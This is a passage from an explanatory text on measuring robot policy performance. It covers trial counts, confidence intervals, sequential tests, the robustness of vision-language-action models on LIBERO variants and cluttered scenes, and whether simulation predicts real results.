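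A robot that has not failed in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. With f = 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at 299 trials, so showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 successes in a row. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs 473 trials. Brooks expects 99.9% reliability to take a decade after a laboratory demonstration, and showing a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. The RL-100 arms' 1,000 undisturbed successes put their average failure rate below about 0.3%.

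All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the conditions stay representative. Physical AI warns that trials sharing a setup or an operator may be related. If a robot makes 300 attempts on one afternoon under one lamp, its record is weak evidence of how it would do under another lamp.

### Comparing two robots

Most robot learning papers aim to show that a new policy is better than an old one, which takes many more trials than roughly estimating one policy's success rate. Suppose two policies succeed in 12 and 14 of 20 trials, or 60% and 70%. If both had a true success rate of 65%, a gap at least that large would still appear in about six out of ten comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 70%, a tester needs about 350 trials of each policy.

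*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These papers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals or a statistical test that paired trials across policies. The sample is small, and Arkhangelskiy works for a robotics company that runs its own leaderboard. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, makes a similar criticism of RoboArena, whose organisers ran thousands of real-robot trials at seven institutions and published neither intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

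Some recent work does better. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 real trials per task for each of four methods, with both success counts and Wilson intervals. When the robot had to lift the lid off a laboratory dish, the new method succeeded 20 times and the best rival 10 times. Their intervals, 49% to 81% and 19% to 51%, overlap slightly, but overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference directly. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, a gap of ten successes or more would occur only about 2% of the time.

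Testers can also learn more from each trial by measuring more than whether it succeeded. Arkhangelskiy timed how long robots took to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and compared the whole distribution of times. With 25 to 30 episodes per object, this distinguished the policies in two pairs that a count of successes within a time limit could not. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a 5-point difference in success rate would take 600 to 1,500 paired trials. However, comparing the distributions shows only that two policies differ, and which one is better may depend on what the user values. One policy ranked third of four on overall speed but first on how often it beat a human operator's time.

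The human operator controlled the same robot arm remotely, so the hardware was equal. Even the best policy was about seven times slower.

### Stopping early

Stopping a comparison as soon as one policy pulls ahead makes an ordinary significance test unreliable, because each look at the results is another chance for a false positive. A tester who checks after every trial and is willing to continue indefinitely will eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical policies.

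Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, designed a test called N-SCORE that permits constant checking. In each round, the old and new policies both attempt the task and receive scores r₀ and r₁ between 0 and 1. The tester keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at 1 and changes after round n to

Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ · (1 + ξ·(r₁ − r₀))

The number ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it using only earlier rounds. If X reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

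A betting analogy explains the 20. X is the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets a share ξ of it on the new policy in every round. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone checks the balance.

Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and the scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure. A round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a round in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Rounds in which both succeed or both fail leave X unchanged. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss are enough, since 1.5^8 is 25.6. Early stopping saves many rounds when the difference between the policies is large. If the true success rates are 90% and 30%, the test typically takes about 13 rounds, but if they are 90% and 85%, it takes roughly 500, even with the best choice of ξ.

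The scores can also give partial credit, which Snyder and colleagues found distinguishes policies in fewer trials. A robot that completes nine-tenths of a task does better than one that never moves, but both have a success rate of zero. On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated episodes, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than the best existing sequential test that scores only success or failure. Typical savings were smaller. The tester must fix the scoring and the error limit in advance. If X never reaches 20, the policies may still differ, because the test limits false alarms more strictly than missed differences.

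### New tasks in a familiar scene

Better statistics make a success rate more precise, but only for the conditions tested. Vision-language-action models are often tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a one-armed robot handles household objects. The standard test has 40 tasks with 50 episodes each. Developers usually train their models on demonstrations of the same 40 tasks, so a high score may show only that the model has learned those tasks in those scenes.

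Two later benchmarks test skills on altered versions of LIBERO. LIBERO-Plus varies the camera, lighting, background, sensor noise, instruction wording, object layout and the robot's starting pose. LIBERO-Pro rewords instructions and changes how objects look. It also requires different movements by swapping the positions of objects or by giving the robot a different task in the same scene.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two models on these benchmarks. One was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence that had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task. The other was their own, based on Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that can interpret images. Before every move, their model reasons in text and then outputs the next position of the robot's hand, and ordinary software moves the arm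 there. They trained it on LIBERO by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, giving it a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

| Test | π0.5, trained on demonstrations | Model trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, average | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-Pro, objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-Pro, instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
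| LIBERO-Pro, positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-Pro, different task | 0.75% | 57.4% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in more than half of the episodes with a different task, so those tasks were possible. π0.5 almost never succeeded, and Tang and colleagues report that it tended to carry out the task it had learned in that scene. Its 96% with reworded instructions therefore looks less impressive, because a model that recognised the scene and paid little attention to the instruction would also score well when the movement it had learned was still correct.

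π0.5 was not simply replaying a recording. It still succeeded in about a fifth of episodes with swapped positions, and it coped with most of the smaller layout changes in LIBERO-Plus. A better description is that it had learned to link each scene to a movement and could adjust the movement a little, but not replace it. This resembles the kicker of 2017 that scored only from the ball position it knew, although π0.5 learned by imitation.

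Reinforcement learning may not explain the other model's flexibility. That model also reasons at length before it moves, and when Tang and colleagues set it to reason less, its success rate on unchanged LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. It also began as a general language model that already understood instructions but had hardly any skill with robots. Separating these causes would require training one starting model in both ways. Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 figures from earlier publications rather than testing it themselves, so some details of the procedure may differ, but that could hardly explain a gap of 57 points.

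In LIBERO-Plus, changing the robot's starting pose lowered the newer model's success rate by 36.5 percentage points. The model also needs about four seconds of computation before each move, even on very fast hardware.

Simulated humanoid robots also lose much of their skill on new tasks. In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 12 policies to control a simulated Unitree G1 in household rooms. The best, XR-1, averaged 80.2% on the tasks it had trained on, 25.2% on new tasks in familiar rooms and 8.2% on new tasks in new rooms. No policy exceeded 15.5% in the new rooms.

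### The best clean score and the best robustness

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released models in simulation on LIBERO and its altered versions, repeating every test three times. "Industrial" refers to the companies that released several of the models. The table gives success rates for unchanged LIBERO, the average over six kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus (excluding changes in wording), two of those six kinds individually, and LIBERO-Para, a separate test with reworded instructions.

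| Model | Unchanged | Changed, average | Camera moved | Robot changed | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 73.9% | 40.2% | 55.6% | 75.7% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 78.8% | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.2% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 75.1% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 74.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 80.5% | 72.7% | 52.6% | 70.5% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 70.7% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 51.2% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 71.3% |

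On unchanged LIBERO, the six models score within 1.6 points of one another. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 ranks first there but fifth on the changed scenes, where π0.5, which was last on unchanged LIBERO, ranks first. The clean ranking can therefore mislead, though six models are too few to establish that clean scores and robustness are unrelated in general. IndustrialVLA-Bench marks the Xiaomi figures as awaiting verification and rates only π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM as faithful to the official procedure. Among those three, GR00T-N1.7 has the best clean score and π0.5 is still the most robust.

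Moving the camera lowered success the most, to an average of 58.3% across the six models. Success averaged 60.4% after changes to the robot and 95.4% after changes to the lighting. A plausible reason is that these models learn how places in the image correspond to places the arm can reach, and a new viewpoint changes that correspondence while new lighting does not.

The average also doesn't show each model's worst case. GR00T-N1.7 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 have similar averages, but one is most affected by a changed robot and the other by a moved camera. For an owner who expects to bump the camera, the moved-camera column is more useful than the average. These tests also change one thing at a time, so they could miss failures like that of the competition-winning ANYmal controller, which fell only when an adversary combined two kinds of disturbance.

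LocoManiLab tested 12 policies at three levels of combined scene changes. At the mildest level, with new textures and lighting, XR-1 had the highest success rate. The second level added camera changes, and the third added extra objects and lens distortion. DM0.5 outperformed XR-1 at both. On single-skill tasks, XR-1's success rate fell from 90.0% to 70.5% between the mildest and strongest levels, while DM0.5's fell from 89.3% to 83.0%.

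Even tests with the same purpose can give different results. With reworded instructions, π0.5 has a success rate of 95.8% in LIBERO-Pro, 86.0% in LIBERO-Plus and 71.3% in LIBERO-Para. IndustrialVLA-Bench also found that LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para rank the six models differently, with Cosmos Policy second on one and fifth on the other. A claim that a model is robust to rewording therefore means little unless its makers say who wrote the new instructions and how much they differ from the originals.

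### Clutter, collisions and clumsy successes

 

LIBERO's tables are fairly tidy. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) introduced 80 household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, set in kitchens, an office and a study. It tested three vision-language-action models in tidy scenes and in scenes with 6 to 15 extra objects placed where the arm would normally pass. It counted a collision if the robot moved another object by more than a centimetre, tilted it noticeably, or kept pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons.

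| Model | Success, tidy | Success, cluttered | Success without collision, cluttered | Episodes with a collision, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 33% | 45% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 28% | 39% |

Clutter lowered every model's success rate by 9 to 13 points, and between a fifth and a third of the remaining successes included a collision. The usual measure counts a run as a success if the robot delivers the apple, even after knocking over a bottle. The first six objects caused most of the harm, and adding up to nine more made little further difference.

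Training π0.5 on cluttered scenes made it much more successful in clutter and only slightly less successful in tidy scenes. Li and colleagues trained versions of the model on equal numbers of demonstrations and tested them on 12 of the tasks. The version trained only on tidy scenes succeeded in 71% of tidy episodes and 24% of cluttered ones, while the version trained only on cluttered scenes succeeded in 67% and 55%.

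RoboPRO's visual changes slightly raised success rates, whereas the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus lowered them. Both results can be true, because RoboPRO shifted the image by at most five pixels, to imitate vibration, and did not move the camera to a new viewpoint. Together they suggest that "robust to camera changes" is too vague a claim to test. In RoboPRO, rewording the instructions lowered success by 6 to 8 points.

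Besides collisions, a success rate leaves out how long the robot took and how smoothly it moved. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) examined only the successful episodes of three models on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. When the camera moved in one group of ten tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 69.7% of episodes and VLANeXt in 68.0%, a gap well within chance. The successful episodes of π0.5 typically took 22.5% longer than with the normal camera, against 4.2% for VLANeXt. Its gripper opened and closed 37.8% more, against 2.5%, and its movements became 24.1% jerkier, against 3.2%.

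In one π0.5 episode, the robot dropped a bowl, picked it up again and still passed. Extra gripper movement may often come from this kind of fumbling, though Higham and colleagues did not count drops directly. They also point out that comparing only successful episodes can distort the results. If a disturbance turns the clumsiest episodes into failures, the remaining successes will look cleaner than before. Testers should therefore report movement quality alongside the success rate.

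### Whether simulated tests predict real ones

Almost all the evidence about changed scenes comes from simulators, where a program can reset the table thousands of times. How useful this evidence is for real robots depends on whether success rates in simulation match those on real robots, or at least rank policies in the same order. The ranking can be wrong, as it was for OpenAI's two block-turning policies, where the one that did better in simulation did much worse than the other on the real hand.

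LocoManiLab offers more encouraging evidence. Wang, Han and colleagues built simulated copies of three real tasks, tested three policies on a physical G1 and in the simulator, and found that the policies ranked similarly in both. The test is small, since a random ordering of three policies would match one time in six. The researchers also caution against comparing the success rates directly, because the scenes differed in shape and a person judged the real trials.

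The work on Qwen3.8-27B allows a comparison of success rates in simulation and on a real robot. Tang and colleagues tested three stages of their model on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled, with 20 trials of picking up an object and 10 of pushing blocks into a row. They had tested the same two tasks in the RoboDojo simulator with a different two-armed robot. The table gives the simulated results for picking up an object twice the weight of those for pushing blocks, to match the real trials.

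| Stage of training | Simulated success rate | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Before robot training | 11.5% | 0 of 30 |
| After training on LIBERO | 32.3% | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| After further training on the two tasks in RoboDojo | 73.7% | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The three stages rank in the same order in simulation and on the real robot, where the model also clearly improved. But the real success rate was lower at every stage. The 90 real trials produced 25 successes, compared with about 35 expected from the simulated rates, a shortfall too large to explain by chance. The change of robot may account for part of it. The stages also differ so much in skill that almost any reasonable simulator would have ranked them correctly. Developers usually need to rank policies that are closer in skill, such as two that are five points apart, which is much harder.

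Simulated trials can also reduce the number of real ones without replacing them. Learning Dexterous Manipulation describes a method that pairs each real trial with a simulated copy. The tester averages the results of a very large number of simulated trials and corrects that average by the mean difference between real and simulated results in the pairs:

estimate = simulated average + (1/n) · Σ (realᵢ − simulatedᵢ)

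The correction removes the simulator's overall bias, but it adds uncertainty of its own, so it helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. In the simplest case, where real and simulated results vary equally and have correlation ρ, the differences have 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real results. The method then saves real trials only if ρ is above 0.5. A correlation of 0.625 saves a quarter of them, which is also the largest saving the survey reports.
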